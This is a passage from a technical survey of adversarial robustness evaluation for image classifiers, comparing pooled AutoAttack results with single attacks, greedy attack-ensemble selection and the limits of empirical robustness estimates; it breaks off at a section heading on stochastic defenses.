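Targeted APGD was by far the most reliable of the four attacks, and using it alone would have come close to the best attack's result on most models. But it trailed Square Attack by 11.9 points on Xiao and colleagues' model and by up to 5.6 points on the MNIST models. Nobody could have known how reliable it was before running the comparison, and a new defense may make it fail in a way that none of these 49 defenses did.

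### The gap between the best attack and the pool

The gap is far smaller than most of the shortfalls. Across the 49 models, its median is 0.02 points, its mean is 0.26 and its maximum is 2.17.

| Gap in percentage points | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 |
| Above 0, up to 0.1 | 22 |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.5 | 8 |
| Above 0.5, up to 1 | 3 |
| Above 1 | 5 |

The five models in the last row account for about two thirds of the total, so the mean says little about a typical model.

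On the CIFAR-10 test set, 0.01 percentage points of accuracy equal one image. On a model by Carmon and colleagues, targeted APGD reduced robust accuracy to 59.54% and the pool of all four attacks reduced it to 59.53%, so the other three attacks together broke only one image that targeted APGD had missed. FAB alone reduced robust accuracy to 60.12%, so it broke almost as many images as targeted APGD, and nearly all of them must have been the same images. On the classifier of Mądry and colleagues, the best single attack reduced robust accuracy to 44.28% and the pool reduced it to 44.04%, a difference of 24 images.

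The largest gap was on one of two models by Wang and Zhang. Robust accuracy was similar under FAB (29.10%) and targeted APGD (29.73%), but pooling the attacks lowered it to 26.93% because the other attacks broke 217 images that FAB had missed. Xiao and colleagues' model had the next largest gap, from 20.44% under Square Attack to 18.50% for the pool.

Gaps of this size can change a ranking. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, three pairs of neighbours swap places when the models are ranked by pooled robust accuracy instead of robust accuracy under each model's strongest single attack. For example, a model by Kim and Wang has 35.41% robust accuracy under its strongest attack, and one by Jang and colleagues has 34.96%. Their pooled figures are 34.22% and 34.95%, so the Jang model is ahead by 0.73 points. The other two reversals involve pooled differences of 0.19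 and 0.03 points, which are too small to matter for most purposes.

A small gap can also be large in proportion to what was left to break, because the gap cannot exceed the robust accuracy that the best attack leaves. On a model by Mustafa and colleagues, FAB left 71 of 10,000 images unbroken and the pool left 28. The gap is only 0.43 points, yet the other attacks broke more than half of the images that survived FAB. This makes no practical difference for a defense that has already failed, but some of the smallest gaps in the table cannot show whether the attacks overlap. For example, two of the eleven zeros come from models on which one attack broke every image.

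### Why some models have a larger gap

The 2019 checklist that recommended per-example reporting acknowledges that the worst single attack often comes very close to the pooled result. The two were within 0.1 points of each other on 33 of these 49 models. This pattern holds best for ordinary adversarially trained models, plausibly because a well-designed attack finds nearly all the adversarial images that similar attacks would find when gradients are a reliable guide. Consistent with this explanation, Mądry and colleagues found that even 100,000 restarts per image ended at very similar loss values.

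Gradient masking can make different attacks fail on different images. If masking is the cause, the gap should be larger where APGD with cross-entropy does unusually badly.

Croce and Hein's tables show this pattern. On nine of the 49 models, APGD with cross-entropy trailed the best attack by more than 15 points. These nine include all five models with a gap above 1 point. Of the other four, two have gaps of 0.51 and 0.65 points, and two have no gap because another attack had already reduced robust accuracy to zero. On the other 40 models, no gap exceeds 0.72 points. This evidence supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because it is a correlation across a few dozen models and the tables don't identify which images each attack broke.

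A wide gap also suggests that the pooled figure may be too high. If several attacks each miss images that another one finds, there are probably images that all of them miss. Xiao and colleagues' defense makes the network's output jump as the input changes, which deprives gradient attacks of useful information. Croce and Hein reran Square Attack on it with 10,000 queries instead of 5,000 and ten restarts instead of one. Robust accuracy was 8.0% on 500 images, compared with 18.50% for the standard pool on the full test set. Giving one suitable attack more queries and restarts lowered the estimate much more than adding the other three attacks had.

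#### Complete and partial masking

Masking doesn't always produce a large gap. Square Attack was the best attack on all nine MNIST models, once in a tie, and it beat both versions of APGD by several points on most of them, which suggests masking. Yet pooling it with the other attacks never lowered robust accuracy by more than about 0.15 points, because Square Attack broke almost every image that the gradient attacks broke.

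The gap is largest when masking weakens every attack somewhat and leaves none clearly strongest. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) give the clearest example in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They trained an MNIST classifier against $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks together, then ran three $\ell_1$ attacks on 1,000 test digits. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. SLIDE and EAD follow gradients, while the Pointwise Attack uses only the predicted label.

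| Model | SLIDE | EAD | Pointwise Attack | Pool | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained on the average over attack types | 66.3% | 62.4% | 68.6% | 53.9% | 8.5 |
| MNIST, trained on the worst attack type | 72.1% | 70.0% | 69.6% | 62.6% | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on the average over attack types | 61.1% | 61.5% | 81.7% | 60.8% | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on the worst attack type | 63.1% | 63.0% | 83.4% | 62.5% | 0.5 |

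On the first MNIST model, the three attacks give robust accuracies between 62% and 69%, only about six points apart, but they break different enough digits that the pooled accuracy is 8.5 points below the lowest of the three. That gap is about four times the largest in Croce and Hein's results. The similarity of the three figures therefore did not mean that the true value was close to 62%. On CIFAR-10, the two gradient attacks agree just as closely, and there the pooled accuracy is close to the lowest single figure.

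Tramèr and Boneh trace the difference to thresholds that MNIST networks learn in their first layer. Some filters don't respond to a pixel until its value passes roughly 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are background with a value of 0, so these filters start switched off and their gradients are zero. An $\ell_1$ attack can change a few pixels by more than 0.3 and switch the filters on, but the gradient doesn't indicate which pixels to change. The Pointwise Attack doesn't use gradients, so it can find adversarial examples for some of the digits on which the other two attacks fail.

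They also tested an MNIST model trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, where the masking was much more severe. Under the $\ell_1$ limit, SLIDE left 66.9% robust accuracy and the Pointwise Attack left 15.0%, a difference of 51.9 points. The pool left 12.1%, which is 2.9 points lower than the Pointwise Attack alone. Insurance was far more valuable for this model than for those in the table, and complementary attacks were less valuable.

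### What counts as a single attack

The size of the gap depends on what the evaluator counts as one attack. AutoAttack's targeted APGD runs a separate search for each of nine target classes, so it is already a pool of nine searches. The small gaps above are therefore differences between a large pool and a somewhat larger one.

Croce and Hein also tested untargeted versions of APGD with the DLR loss and of FAB, each from five random starts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the nine targeted runs of APGD gave lower robust accuracy than the five untargeted runs in 35 of 36 comparisons. The largest difference was on Kim and Wang's model, where robust accuracy was 48.41% with the untargeted runs and 35.93% with the targeted ones. On MNIST, the untargeted version was usually the stronger attack. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because targeting a class also changes the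 search and the targeted version had more runs.

The gap between the pooled result and the best single attack depends heavily on what counts as one attack. On Carmon and colleagues' model, the gap is 0.01 points if targeted APGD counts as one attack. If the evaluator replaces the targeted attacks with their untargeted versions when choosing the best single attack, the best is FAB at 60.62%, which is 1.09 points above AutoAttack's pooled figure of 59.53%. This comparison still treats five random starts as one attack.

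Goodfellow's trial on MNIST shows the same ambiguity. The target was a digit classifier with some resistance to $\ell_\infty$ changes, and the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pool contained a PGD attack of 40 steps, another of 1,000 smaller steps, and random noise to detect gradient masking. With a single random start for each PGD attack, the pool was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone. Adding several restarts of each PGD attack strengthened the pool further. Goodfellow reports the results as curves of success and failure at different confidence thresholds and gives no figures for the differences.

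The slight improvement is unsurprising because both PGD attacks follow the same gradients and differ mainly in the number and size of their steps. The one that uses more compute should therefore succeed on most of the images that the other breaks. The trial shows that pooling two settings of one method can add little, but it didn't include attacks as different as APGD and Square Attack. It also makes the contribution of restarts visible, whereas an evaluator who treated "PGD with restarts" as one attack would have credited the same improvement to a stronger attack.

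Newer attacks blur the distinction further. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, present the Probability Margin Attack as an individual attack and test it on 29 of the highest-ranked RobustBench models. Its loss is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class:

$$L_{\text{pm}}=p_{\max}-p_y$$

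The gradient of this loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the untargeted cross-entropy loss and a targeted version aimed at the most probable wrong class. So a single run combines two kinds of search that an evaluator might otherwise run separately and pool.

The attack can also restart from random points. The early steps of each run either raise the probability of the leading wrong class or lower that of the correct class, alternating between restarts. Later steps use the full loss. For each input, the attack returns the altered image with the highest loss across all runs. If the loss is the full probability margin, this selection never picks a correctly labelled image over a mislabelled one, because the margin is positive exactly when the model mislabels the image. Selecting by cross-entropy can make that mistake.

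Pooling an attack with others may add little if that attack already pools results across several objectives and restarts. A small gap in that case is not a reason to avoid taking the worst case for each input. Without per-input selection, for example, the success rate of targeted APGD would be that of its best single target position, which could be much lower than the rate for its nine runs together.

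### More recent models

In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each part of AutoAttack contributes on newer models. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four models. Three were robust models from RobustBench without known gradient masking, two of them convolutional networks and one a vision transformer. The fourth, a sparse ResNet-18, relies on obfuscated gradients. The table gives the share of images broken after each attack in the sequence, with random starting points and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

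| Model | APGD with cross-entropy | After targeted APGD | After FAB | After Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 28.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 38.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| XCiT-L12 transformer | 40.0% | 41.9% | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| Sparse ResNet-18 | 65.6% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 86.3% |

On the three models without known masking, FAB and Square Attack together found at most one image in 1,000 that the two APGD attacks had missed. Changing the random starts or averaging the gradients over repeated computations moved the transformer's final robust accuracy by about the same amount, from 41.9% to 42.1%. What FAB and Square Attack add on these models is therefore too small to distinguish from the effect of minor settings. Under an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, neither attack added anything.

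The attacks ran in sequence, so each was tried only on the examples that earlier attacks had failed to break. FAB could therefore add nothing without being a weak attack. We also can't tell from these figures how much targeted APGD overlaps with the cross-entropy version. Targeted APGD adds 1.9 to 3.6 points on the three models, but it might have reached the same total alone, as it nearly did on similar models in 2020.

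Melis and colleagues conclude that FAB and Square Attack aren't worth the extra computation for standard robust models that don't obfuscate their gradients. This is reasonable when the evaluator already knows that a model belongs to that group, but with a new defense, running a gradient-free attack is one of the main ways to find out. On the sparse ResNet-18, Square Attack added 9.6 to 10.9 points depending on the settings, so an evaluator who stopped after the two APGD attacks would have wrongly counted about one image in ten as robust.

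Agreement between attacks also seems to depend on whether the test uses the norm that the model was trained for. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with a larger pool of gradient-based attacks. On four CIFAR-10 models trained only for the $\ell_2$ norm, the two pools gave $\ell_2$ robust accuracies within 0.1 points of each other. On ten ImageNet models trained for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the larger pool gave a lower $\ell_2$ robust accuracy for every model, by 0.4 to 4.8 points. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the pools differed by less than 1 point on the same ten models, and AutoAttack usually gave the lower figure. The comparison doesn't show whether such gaps arise because the attacks complement each other or because some are individually stronger, but it is consistent with what Tramèr and Boneh saw on MNIST, where a model trained for one norm masked its gradients under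 another. Close agreement between attacks under the training norm is therefore weak evidence that one attack will be enough under a different norm.

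## Diminishing returns and the limits of a larger pool

On most of the 49 models that Croce and Hein tested, the whole pool of attacks broke only a few more images than the best single attack. Attacks break many of the same images, and this overlap can only increase as the pool grows. An evaluator with limited computing time therefore has to choose which attacks to run, and eventually has to interpret the result when additional attacks break no new images.

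### Why an attack's marginal gain can only shrink

The marginal gain of an attack is the number or share of inputs that it breaks and the rest of the pool doesn't. Let $B_a$ be the set of inputs that attack $a$ breaks. A pool $P$ then breaks the share

$$F(P)=\frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\bigcup_{a\in P}B_a\Big|$$

This is a coverage function: each attack covers a set of inputs, and the pool covers everything that at least one attack covers. If a larger pool $Q$ contains all the attacks in $P$, then for any further attack $a$

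$$F(Q\cup\{a\})-F(Q)\;\le\;F(P\cup\{a\})-F(P)$$

The left side counts the inputs that $a$ breaks and that survive every attack in $Q$. Those inputs also survive $P$, because $P$ contains only attacks from $Q$, so the right side counts them too. This property is called submodularity. Liu and colleagues prove it for pools of attacks, and also prove that adding an attack never lowers the share of broken inputs.

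The ten-input example, in which attacks A, B and C together break seven inputs, shows the property at work.

| Attack | Gain alone | Gain after one other attack | Gain after both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 after B, 2 after C | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 after A, 4 after C | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 after A, 3 after B | 1 |

An attack's gain never rises when more attacks run before it. But this holds for each attack separately, so gains don't have to fall from one attack to the next. The gains are 4, 2 and 1 in the order A, B, C, but 3, 4 and 0 in the order C, B, A. An evaluator who stopped after C in the second order, expecting the next attack to add fewer than 3, would miss four inputs.

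The rule allows two shortcuts. An attack that adds nothing to the current pool will still add nothing as the pool grows, so the evaluator can drop it. If the evaluator has measured how much each remaining candidate would add to the pool on its own, adding several of them can't gain more than the sum of those amounts. Both shortcuts apply only to attacks the evaluator has already run on this model, and an untried attack could still break every surviving example.

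### Greedy selection

There are far more attacks than anyone would want to run on every model. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, covers more than 100 implementations in over 800 configurations. A simple way to choose $k$ of them is greedy selection, which starts with the attack that breaks the most inputs, then repeatedly adds the attack that breaks the most inputs that no attack in the pool has broken.

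Greedy selection can miss the best pool. Suppose the evaluator can run only two attacks in the ten-input example. A and B each break four inputs, so they tie for the first choice. If the evaluator picks A, the best second choice is B, and the pair breaks six inputs, but B and C together would have broken seven.

When all attacks cost the same, the loss has a limit. Let $F^*$ be the share of inputs that the best pool of $k$ attacks breaks, and $F$ the share that the greedy pool has broken so far. The best pool must break at least $F^*-F$ that the greedy pool hasn't. Its $k$ attacks divide those inputs among them, so at least one attack would add $(F^*-F)/k$ or more, and the greedy choice adds at least as much as that one. Each step therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining shortfall. After $k$ steps

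$$F_{\text{greedy}}\;\ge\;\Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac1k\big)^k\Big)F^*\;\ge\;\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)F^*\;\approx\;0.63\,F^*$$

For two attacks, the first bound is 75%, and the greedy pair in the example reaches six sevenths, or 86%. Finding the best pool exactly is NP-hard. For the general problem, where attacks take different amounts of compute, Liu and colleagues cite a proof that even guaranteeing a fraction above $1-1/e$ is NP-hard.

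A guarantee of 63% of the best pool's successes is weak for measuring robustness. If the best pool breaks 60% of the inputs, greedy selection is guaranteed to break only 38%, so the evaluator could report 62% robust accuracy instead of 40%. Greedy selection usually does much better, because one strong attack alone tends to break most of the inputs that the best pool would. The guarantee is also relative to the candidate attacks, since even the best pool is poor if all of them are.

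### AutoAE: the most gain per step

Attacks rarely cost the same, and most of them can run for more or fewer steps. AutoAE, the method that Liu and colleagues developed, treats each combination of an attack $a$ and a number of steps $t$ as a separate candidate. Let $Q(A)$ be the share of correctly classified inputs that pool $A$ breaks. At each round AutoAE adds the candidate with the highest

$$\frac{Q(A\text{ with }\langle a,t\rangle\text{ added})-Q(A)}{t}$$

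It stops when the best candidate adds nothing or would exceed the limit on total steps. It then deletes any run that a longer run of the same attack makes redundant.

Their main theorem concerns the steps that AutoAE actually uses. If the finished pool $A$ uses $T$ steps, then

$$Q(A)\;\ge\;\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)\max_{A'}\,Q\big(A'(T)\big)$$

where $A'(T)$ is any pool built from the same candidates and cut off after $T$ steps. $T$ can be much smaller than the limit that the evaluator set. Suppose the limit is 100 steps. A quick attack breaks 2 inputs in one step, and a slow one breaks 90 inputs but none before its hundredth step. The quick attack gains 2 inputs per step and the slow one 0.9, so AutoAE picks the quick one. The slow attack no longer fits, and AutoAE stops with 2 broken inputs. The theorem still holds, because no pool could have done better in a single step.

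A second theorem shows that, with no limit on steps, AutoAE's pool needs on average at most four times as many steps to break an input as the fastest possible pool. Both theorems apply to the model and images on which AutoAE builds the pool, so experiments are needed to show whether the pool works on other models.

Liu and colleagues built one pool for the $\ell_\infty$ norm and one for $\ell_2$, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and two adversarially trained models that ranked only 49th and 14th on their RobustBench leaderboards. They set a limit of 1,000 steps, of which the $\ell_\infty$ pool used 633: 32 of APGD with cross-entropy, 63 of FAB, 160 of APGD with the DLR loss and 378 of MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at several wrong classes. They then ran both pools unchanged on 45 defenses from the top of the leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

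AutoAE never gave a higher robust accuracy than AutoAttack. On 29 defenses, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the lowest known at the time, though most of the improvements were tiny.

| Reduction from AutoAttack's figure, in points | Number of defenses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 |
| Above 0, up to 0.1 | 25 |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.5 | 6 |
| Above 0.5 | 3 |

The median reduction is 0.04 percentage points, or four images in 10,000. This is good evidence that a short, automatically chosen pool can replace AutoAttack on adversarially trained models. It also suggests that attacks of this kind could succeed on few additional images.

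Liu and colleagues report one result that doesn't fit the pattern of diminishing returns. Using a separate pool built for the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defense, they measured 46.3% robust accuracy, against 66.53% with the general pool. The separate pool consists of MultiTargeted, APGD with cross-entropy, FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the general pool already contains the first three. A drop of 20 points from adding one familiar gradient attack and changing the step counts would be remarkable. Anyone who wants to rely on this result should first check that the altered images satisfy the threat model.

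Liu and colleagues name several weaknesses of AutoAE. It may do badly if the candidate attacks are too similar, or if the model used for construction is so weak that good and bad pools break it equally well. It also only adds attacks, so it cannot swap one for another. In the ten-input example, exchanging A for C would turn the greedy pair into the best pair.

### The distance to the attack frontier

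A pool that beats AutoAttack may still be far from the best result that the available attacks could give. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed measuring this gap by running a large collection of attacks at full length to obtain its attack frontier. They then compare ensembles that need less compute with that frontier across all perturbation limits at once.

#### The Attack Optimality Index

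The comparison uses the area under the curve of robust accuracy against the limit $\varepsilon$. A stronger attack pushes the curve down and leaves a smaller area. Let $\varepsilon_{\min}$ be the limit at which the frontier reaches zero robust accuracy, $\rho(0)$ the clean accuracy, and $\text{Area}_a$ the area under attack $a$'s curve up to $\varepsilon_{\min}$. The Attack Optimality Index, which comes from *AttackBench*, is

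$$\text{AOI}(a)=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-\text{Area}_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-\text{Area}_{\text{frontier}}}$$

The term $\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the area left by an attack that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_{\min}$, which scores 0. An attack that matches the frontier at every limit scores 1. The area equals the average, over the test set, of the smaller of $\varepsilon_{\min}$ and the distance at which the attack succeeds on each input.

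In the earlier example with four inputs, attack A succeeded at distances 2, 5, 9 and 12, attack B at 6, 3, 10 and 7, and the pool at 2, 3, 9 and 7, so $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is 9. With distances capped at $\varepsilon_{\min}$, A's area is $(2+5+9+9)/4=6.25$, B's is also 6.25, and the pool's is 5.25. Each attack therefore scores $(9-6.25)/(9-5.25)$, or 73%, and the two together score 100%.

That 100% score depends on which attacks are in the collection. If a third attack succeeds at distances 1, 1, 4 and 4, adding it lowers the frontier and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ becomes 4. The pool of A and B then scores 50%, although A, B and the model are unchanged.

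Diminishing returns also apply to distances. An attack helps on an input only if it finds a shorter distance than the best so far, and the shorter that best distance already is, the less it can be reduced.

#### Dividing up the queries

Scionis and colleagues collected seven attacks that search for the smallest successful change. Together the attacks cover the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_0$ norms, the last of which counts how many values the attacker changes. One attack is their own version of APGD, which tightens its limit after each success. They ran each attack without a target class and towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and added five random restarts where the attack allows them. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries, with each forward or backward pass through the network counted as one.

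A greedy procedure then divides a fixed number of queries among these runs.

1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. Consider raising each run's allocation to a higher multiple of 100, up to 1,000.
3. Divide the resulting improvement in the mean index by the number of extra queries, and make the change with the highest ratio.
4. Repeat until no change improves the index or fits the budget.

Extending a run requires only the additional queries, because the attack can resume where it stopped. Restarts become available only once the basic run is active, and a less likely target class can't receive more queries than a more likely one. Scionis and colleagues describe the procedure as a heuristic and don't prove a bound like AutoAE's. They saved the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each version extends the previous one, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue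 later.

The experiment used 30 adversarially trained models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. The procedure chose the ensembles using 17 of the models, and the other 13 were held out to test the ensembles. The next table gives the mean index on the held-out models, as a percentage.

| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
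| $\ell_1$ | 97.83 | 97.83 | 98.61 | 98.94 |
| $\ell_2$ | 97.14 | 98.83 | 99.36 | 99.56 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 99.23 | 99.29 | 99.47 | 99.57 |

Tripling the budget raises the index by 1.12 points for $\ell_1$, 0.73 for $\ell_2$ and 0.28 for $\ell_\infty$. For every norm, the first 4,000 extra queries raise it by at least roughly twice as much as the next 4,000. Scionis and colleagues suggest that $\ell_\infty$ gains least because researchers have worked on it most, so its attacks already perform close to their best at low budgets.

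When the $\ell_\infty$ ensemble grew from 4,000 to 8,000 queries, 3,800 of the additional queries were used for random restarts of two versions of APGD already in the ensemble. Most of the next 4,000 were used for an attack that was new to it.

The ensembles scored almost as well on the held-out models as on the 17 used to build them, with a difference below 0.4 points for every norm and budget. This suggests they would also work well on new adversarially trained models. It doesn't show how they would do on other kinds of defense, because none of the 30 models uses one.

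#### Wins and losses against AutoAttack

At 12,000 queries, the ensembles match or beat AutoAttack's index on all 13 held-out models for $\ell_1$, on 12 for $\ell_2$ and on 10 for $\ell_\infty$. The index somewhat favours the ensembles, because the frontier consists of the same attacks as they do and because Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve from ten limits per model.

Robust accuracy at the single limit normally used for each norm is a test on AutoAttack's own ground, and the picture is more mixed.

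| Norm | Held-out models on which the 12,000-query ensemble is at least as strong | Mean advantage over AutoAttack, in points |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 10 of 13 | 0.6 |
| $\ell_2$ | 13 of 13 | 1.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 5 of 13 | −0.2 |

The ensemble and AutoAttack tie on four of the five $\ell_\infty$ models in the last row, one of them at 0% robust accuracy, and the ensemble is ahead by 0.2 points on the fifth. AutoAttack also used fewer queries, because it stops attacking an image once it has broken it. It never averaged more than about 7,000 queries per image on a held-out model. AutoAttack is therefore still the better choice for a single $\ell_\infty$ figure on an adversarially trained model. The ensembles are better for $\ell_2$ and for anyone who needs the whole curve, which AutoAttack can produce only by running again at each limit.

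#### Rankings that depend on the limit

The whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation limit matters because the ranking of defenses can change along it. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, a CIFAR-10 model by Wang and colleagues has 70.3% robust accuracy at the usual limit of 0.5, compared with 58.9% for one by Maini and colleagues, but the model by Maini and colleagues has higher robust accuracy at larger limits.

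To rank defenses without choosing a limit, Scionis and colleagues compare each one with a hypothetical composite defense that is as robust on each input as the most robust model in their set. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its curve divided by the area under the composite's. The Maini model scores 60.4% and the Wang model 59.5%, so the Wang model is slightly behind overall despite leading by 11 points at one limit.

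This ranking averages over very large changes as well as small ones, so it does not measure robust accuracy at a stated limit. An evaluator whose threat model fixes the limit at 0.5 should still prefer the Wang model. Each norm also needs its own ranking. A model by Gowal and colleagues ranks first of the 20 CIFAR-10 models under $\ell_\infty$, but 13th under $\ell_0$, 14th under $\ell_1$ and 16th under $\ell_2$.

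#### Rejecting a weak defense early

Adding queries can lower a robustness curve but never raise it, which can save work when comparing two defenses. Suppose an evaluator has tested an established defense with 12,000 queries per image and wants to know whether a new one is better. The evaluator first tests the new defense with 4,000 queries on the same images. If its curve is already below the established defense's curve, the evaluator can reject it without running the other 8,000 queries. If the curves are close or cross, the evaluator continues the same run.

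For example, Scionis and colleagues report that under $\ell_\infty$, the Maini model's curve at 4,000 queries is below the Gowal model's curve at 12,000 queries for every perturbation size.

The rule can reject a new defense but can't show that it is better, because a defense that looks better after 4,000 queries may look worse after 12,000. The rule also relies on the established defense's curve being accurate. If that defense only appears strong because it masks its gradients, the evaluator may reject the better defense.

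### Why a flat curve doesn't prove robustness

Adding attacks and queries can stop lowering robust accuracy even when some of the remaining inputs are not robust. Scionis and colleagues tested their $\ell_\infty$ ensemble on an ImageNet model by Engstrom and colleagues. The ensemble left 33.7% robust accuracy with 4,000 queries and 33.6% with 8,000, but AutoAttack left 32.2% with an average of 3,244 queries.

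How much a pool of attacks misses depends on whether its attacks fail on the same inputs. Suppose each of three attacks misses 10% of the inputs that have an adversarial version. If the misses are independent, the pool misses only 0.1% of those inputs. If the attacks share a weakness and miss exactly the same inputs, the pool still misses 10%, and measured robust accuracy stays the same after the first attack, no matter how many more attacks with that weakness are added.

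#### A plateau at 10%

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) documents such a case step by step. The defense combines several networks and trains them to disagree about the wrong classes, in the hope that no small change to an input will fool them all. Its designers had tested it with many attacks and reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.01.

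Three of those attacks, BIM, PGD and MIM, are nearly the same algorithm. BIM and PGD differ only in whether they start at the original image or at a random point near it. If one of the three fails, the others probably will too, so the number of attacks on the list was weak evidence of robustness. The designers had also run each of the three for only ten iterations. Tramèr and colleagues began by correcting PGD's settings.

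| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| PGD with steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| More than 250 iterations | 10% |
| 250 iterations, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack added | 5% |
| Brendel–Bethge attack repeated on the survivors | 0% |

PGD had converged by 250 iterations, and longer runs broke no more images. An evaluator who stopped there could have reported 10% robust accuracy and cited the flat curve as evidence, but every surviving image had an adversarial version within the perturbation limit.

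Repeating PGD from new starting points broke some of them, and the Brendel–Bethge attack broke the rest. PGD starts near the original image and moves outwards, while the Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong and follows the decision boundary back towards the original.

The Brendel–Bethge attack lowered robust accuracy by fewer percentage points than changing PGD's step size had, but it broke every remaining image, which changed the conclusion from slight robustness to none. When few inputs survive, the share of survivors that a new attack breaks is therefore more informative than the drop in percentage points.

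#### Attacks designed for the defense

Standard attacks with better settings broke the ensemble-diversity defense. Other defenses make every standard attack fail for the same reason, and then only an attack written for that defense will help. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they studied, mostly by finding a loss that gradient descent could follow. One of the thirteen, with a reported robust accuracy of 57% on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031, passed its networks' outputs through a chain of functions that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing those functions during the attack and using a different loss brought robust accuracy below 20%. The usual ways of enlarging a pool then helped. Aiming at all nine wrong classes, starting five times for each, and counting a success at any step brought robust accuracy below 5%.

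The "ensemble everything everywhere" defense, whose robustness AutoAttack greatly overestimated, shows even more clearly how little pooling can contribute. Its designers claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a larger model that isn't public, so Zhang and colleagues trained their own with the official code and attacked it on 100 images.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
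| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy with a simpler rule for combining predictions | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over repeated runs | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |
| A separate adaptive attack based on APGD | 13.8% |
| Pool of the last two | 10.9% |

An attack designed for this defense lowered robust accuracy to about 50 points below AutoAttack's figure. Pooling the two adaptive attacks lowered it by another 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs, which occurs because the defense is randomized. Both attacks rely on the same simplified copy of the defense, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the true value is close to 10.9%.

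The guarantees for greedy selection compare a pool only with others made from the same candidates, so they don't cover adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defenses they studied. Scionis and colleagues mention Adaptive AutoAttack, which has since automated part of the work by tuning the settings of attacks. Their own ensembles contain only white-box gradient attacks, and they warn that these don't give a faithful result for defenses that obfuscate gradients or contain non-differentiable parts.

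An evaluator can at least test whether an attack is strong enough for a particular defense. Zhang and colleagues used a method by Zimmermann and colleagues that retrains the network's last layer so that every test input is certain to have an adversarial version nearby. An adequate attack should find all of them. The attack from the defense's original evaluation succeeded on only 60% of the inputs, which showed that it was too weak before anyone had written a better one. An attack that passes may still be too weak, because the adversarial images the test creates may be easier to find than those for the original network.

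### When a proof settles the question

A proof of robustness can show that a flat curve has nearly reached the bottom. If a computer can prove that no allowed change to an input alters the model's answer, then no attack will ever break that input, including attacks that nobody has invented. The share of test inputs with such a proof is the verified robust accuracy, and

$$\text{verified robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{pooled robust accuracy}$$

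Croce and Hein could bound the robust accuracy of one digit classifier from both sides. When the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.3, the verified lower bound is 93.32% and the upper bound from the pooled attacks is 93.96%. Of the 10,000 test images, 9,332 are proven robust and 604 are broken, including those the model gets wrong without any change. The remaining 64 are undecided. Each either has an adversarial version that AutoAttack missed or is robust in a way the proof method wasn't precise enough to show.

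No future attack can lower this model's robust accuracy by more than 0.64 points under that threat model. The attacks alone could not have established this limit. Square Attack left robust accuracy at 93.97%, and adding the other three attacks broke only one more image, but the estimate for the ensemble-diversity defense had seemed just as stable at 10%.

Few evaluators can prove a lower bound on robust accuracy above zero, because most networks don't allow such a proof. For most image classifiers, the bound is still zero. Croce and Hein noted in 2020 that provable defenses couldn't match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may make large changes.

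## Stochastic defenses: when pooling counts luck as success

A stochastic defense uses randomness each time it runs, for example by adding noise to an image before classifying it. The model may therefore mislabel an altered image on one run and label it correctly on the next. Pooling counts an input as broken after a single wrong label, even if an attacker couldn't reliably reproduce it, and each additional attack is another chance for such an error. As a result, the pooled error can exceed the true error, which can't happen with a deterministic model and valid attacks.

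### From broken inputs to error probabilities

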